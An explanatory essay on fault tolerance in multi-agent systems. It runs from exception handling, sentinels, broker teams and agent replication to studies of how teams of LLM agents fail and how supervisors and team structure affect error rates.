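In *An Idealized Fault-Tolerant Architectural Component*, Guerra, Rubira and de Lemos start from an older pattern that splits a component into a normal part, which does the work and detects errors, and an abnormal part, which tries to recover from them. The caller gets a normal response, an interface exception if the request was invalid, or a failure exception if the request was valid but the component could not carry it out.

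The two exceptions call for different reactions. If the Registrar returns an interface exception because a student number has too few digits, the Advisor should correct the number. If it returns a failure exception because the university's database is down, the Advisor should wait or try another provider.

Guerra and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a pump that drains a mine. A control station switches the pump on and off according to the water level, and the pump sometimes fails to react. The normal part therefore combines the pump with a sensor that detects flowing water. After each command, a connector between the two checks the sensor. If the pump should be running and no water flows, the connector raises an internal exception, and the abnormal part repeats the command. If that doesn't help, the control station receives a failure exception. The control station's code doesn't change,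 and its developer only has to decide what to do when the pump has really failed.

The design assumes that faults in the pump are temporary and that the sensor works. A sensor stuck at "no flow" would make a healthy pump look broken. The component also finishes one request before it accepts the next, so a command to switch off would wait while the abnormal part is still trying to switch the pump on.

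Exceptions are also mishandled between components from different developers, because a component's developer doesn't know where others will use it and the engineer who assembles the system often cannot see its code. In their work with Brazilian companies, Castor Filho, Guerra and colleagues repeatedly found that an exception arrived without the information needed to handle it, or that the receiving component ignored it and the error spread (*A systematic approach for structuring exception handling in robust component-based software*). They recommend that all developers share a small set of general exception types. Each developer handles the problems specific to their own component, and the assembling engineer writes handlers for the general types. The engineer can then replace a component without rewriting those handlers.

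### Watching from outside

In an open system, an agent's developer may not have written any exception handlers. One solution is a sentinel, an agent that monitors the messages other agents send and receive for signs of trouble. An exception-handling service extends this to the whole system. Its sentinels report symptoms, and the service looks up the likely cause and a remedy in a shared knowledge base.

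The knowledge base is reusable because many failures depend on the protocol, not the subject. In a contract net, the agent chosen for a task can die before finishing it, whether the task is booking a course or moving a load. The service detects that the agent has stopped responding and tells the initiator to award the task again. Parsons and Klein, in *Towards robust multi-agent systems*, apply such a service to lost messages in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit prices. *Fault Tolerance through Interaction and Mutual Cooperation* describes special agents, called Arbiters, that help ordinary agents recover.

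When an agent does not reply, a sentinel cannot tell whether it is dead or slow. If one reply in a thousand takes longer than the time limit, a system with 10,000 requests a day produces ten false alarms a day, and after each one two agents may do the same job. A longer limit reduces the false alarms but delays the response to real failures. A sentinel also has access only to messages, so it does not catch a well-formed booking for the wrong term. Some failures cannot be traced to a single agent. Commentators partly blamed the stock market crash of 1987 on trading programs, each of which may have followed its own rules correctly.

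### Brokers that replace one another

Many systems route requests through a broker, which finds a suitable provider, much as the controllers do in MAS-CF. If the only broker fails, healthy agents can no longer reach each other.

A broker team removes this single point of failure. The brokers are jointly committed to keeping every agent connected and to keeping a minimum number of brokers running. When a broker disappears, the others take over its agents and start a new broker if fewer than the minimum remain, so the agents need no recovery code.

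The approach is weakest when a network fault separates brokers without stopping them. Suppose a team of four has a minimum of three, and the network splits it into two pairs. Each pair treats the other two brokers as failed and starts a replacement. The extra brokers do little harm if they only pass on messages. But if they also recorded who had the last place on a course, each half could give that place to a different person.

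### Copies of the agents that matter

Replication protects an agent against crashes by running copies of it on different machines. In active replication, every copy processes every message, so if one crashes, another can continue at once. In passive replication, one copy works and regularly sends its state to the others, which uses fewer resources but takes longer to recover. Replicating every agent takes a lot of resources with either method. Briot, Aknine and colleagues point out that agents join, leave and change roles, so a choice made at design time about which agents to replicate may be wrong later.

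The DARX framework (Marin and colleagues, 2007) replicates agents selectively and changes the selection during the run. In *Dynamic and Adaptive Replication for Large-Scale Reliable Multi-Agent Systems*, Guessoum, Briot and colleagues write that the system estimates how critical each agent is from the intention of its messages, such as whether they request or inform, and from statistics such as its communication load. The estimate determines the number of copies and whether replication is active or passive.

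As an example of the possible gain, suppose each copy of an agent crashes in 10 per cent of runs, independently of the others, and an agent is lost only when all its copies crash. Three agents would cause damage of 20, 3 and 1 respectively if lost, and the machines have room for three spare copies.

| Damage if the agent is lost | Expected damage, one spare each | Spares by criticality | Expected damage |
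|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.24 | 3 | 0.15 |

If the first and last agents then swap roles and the copies stay where they are, the expected damage rises to 2.03, more than eight times the expected damage with one spare per agent. A targeted allocation is therefore better than an even one only while the estimate is current.

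*Towards reliable multi-agent systems* (Guessoum, Briot and colleagues, 2010) compares estimating how critical an agent is from its role with estimating it from the dependences between agents. Roles are easy to interpret, but somebody has to decide how critical each one is. Dependences come from the running system, though they may miss an agent that others need rarely but urgently, such as one that shuts the system down.

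Copies don't help against a fault in the program, because every copy that processes the fatal message crashes. Copies of an LLM agent may also reply differently to the same messages, so active replicas can end up in different states. Passive replication suits LLM agents better, and Anthropic's session log similarly lets a new control program continue from the last recorded event. But if the log contains a false statement, the replacement receives it too.

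### How teams of language models fail

LLM agents seldom crash. More often they keep running but do the wrong thing, so engineers need to know which errors are common before they can decide what to monitor. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST, by having people read 150 traces. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, which agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77, then helped label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

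| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

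The largest failure mode in the category of misalignment between agents is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without this mode, the category accounts for about 19 per cent of failures. A simple program could detect repeated steps, the most common failure mode overall, by comparing messages. A faulty check is much harder to detect, because the component that should have found the error has approved it.

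Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and programmer. It originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0 per cent). Clearer roles, which among other things stopped a subordinate from ending a conversation early, raised this to 11 (34.4 per cent). With a new workflow, in which the agents repeated their work until a senior agent confirmed that the points raised in review had been addressed, it completed 13 (40.6 per cent). With so few tasks, luck could explain much of the gain, and even the best version failed on most of them. Similar changes to AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, had mixed results on mathematical problems.

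Later work suggests that MAST describes well how a team of agents fails at a set task, but leaves out many failures in building, connecting and maintaining the software. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (October 2026) collected failures from research papers and from developers' fault reports on GitHub, and sorted them into 65 types. Of the GitHub cases, 63 per cent belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart among the 65 types, and MAST distinguished more finely between failures of coordination.

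*When Errors Become Narratives* (June 2026) examines failures in a system in daily use, of a kind that no benchmark would record. No task visibly failed and every detector showed normal, and people discovered the problems hours to months later. For each case, the study records how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it.

Labels are also less certain than a kappa of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (August 2026), three experienced annotators sorted failures into four categories derived from MAST, and their agreement on the main category was only 0.62 on a related measure. All three chose the same step as the point of failure in 74 per cent of cases. An automatic supervisor that picks a remedy by category would therefore often pick one that a competent engineer would not.

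*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (July 2026) derives the categories from each system's own traces instead, because a general list doesn't cover that system's tools and roles, though MAST remained a strong baseline in its experiments. Any such list also needs testing on successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) focuses on runs that went wrong over several rounds of messages, but a pattern common in those may be just as common in successful runs, in which case a monitor that reacted to it would interrupt successful runs too.

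### How the arrangement affects errors

If agents make mistakes like these, the connections between them determine how far the mistakes spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its agents also communicated directly. The study tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

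Kim and colleagues' best-known figures are error growth factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They estimated these from the text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so the first figure does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate that failed tasks increase by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates in the same study imply a factor of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the rest. When the analysis controlled for other team properties, the growth factor had no significant effect on success.

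The type of task mattered much more, as the average success rates show:

| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but the Minecraft planning tasks do not. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on planning and software repair,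 but the differences on software repair were small, and each configuration attempted only 20 of those tasks.

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that a team brings little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They also fitted a formula that chose the best arrangement for 87 per cent of configurations left out of the fitting. It did less well with three newer models on the web research tasks, where it favoured a hybrid team for all three although a hybrid team was best for none. With both newer Gemini models, even independent teams did slightly better than a single agent.

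*From Spark to Fire* (March 2026) helps explain why communication between agents can both remove errors and spread them. Agents that work together filter out mistakes that only one of them makes. But when they repeatedly reuse one another's text, a single error can spread until the whole team agrees on something false. A coordinator that checks results before sharing them interrupts this process, provided it has not already read the same false text.

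### What a supervisor costs

Supervision uses time and computing power. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Because the total budget was fixed, each agent in a team had less of it for reasoning about its own part of the task.

A coordinator also limits how large the team can be. If each worker takes 60 seconds to produce a report and the coordinator takes 10 seconds to check one, six workers keep the coordinator constantly busy, and a seventh only lengthens the queue. The best size depends on the job. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found that agents building web applications each used the least text in teams of about eight. Kim and colleagues expected individual agents to run short of computing budget in teams of more than three or four, but one of the two models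 they tested at different team sizes did best with seven.

The supervisor can fail too. Suppose a checker rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. After a rejection the worker tries once more, and the system accepts the second answer unchecked. The checker breaks down in 3 per cent of runs, and those runs fail.

| Worker's success rate alone | With the checker, if the second try is independent | With the checker, if the worker repeats its mistakes |
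|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.8% | 87.3% |
| 97% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

The checker improves the weaker worker's results but worsens the better one's, because the better worker leaves fewer errors to catch while the checker breaks down just as often. If the worker's failures are correlated, so that it fails again wherever it failed the first time, the checker worsens the results of both.

A coordinator's failures can also matter more than a worker's, since its plan determines what all the other agents do. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (June 2026) traced failures in four areas, including research and programming, and found that the coordinator was the main point of failure. Kim and colleagues, however, found that a strong model was slightly more useful in the workers than in the coordinator. With GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, a team solved 21 per cent of the web research tasks when the workers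 had the stronger model and 19 per cent when the coordinator had it. Both results can be true, because bad plans may cause most failures even if a stronger coordinator cannot make up for workers that don't find the information.

Finally, the designer has to decide whether the agents wait or continue without supervision when the supervisor stops. If they wait, one fault halts the whole system. Waiting is still safer for the software that checks payments against a budget, but continuing may be safer for the mine pump, because the water keeps rising while the pump waits for permission to start.
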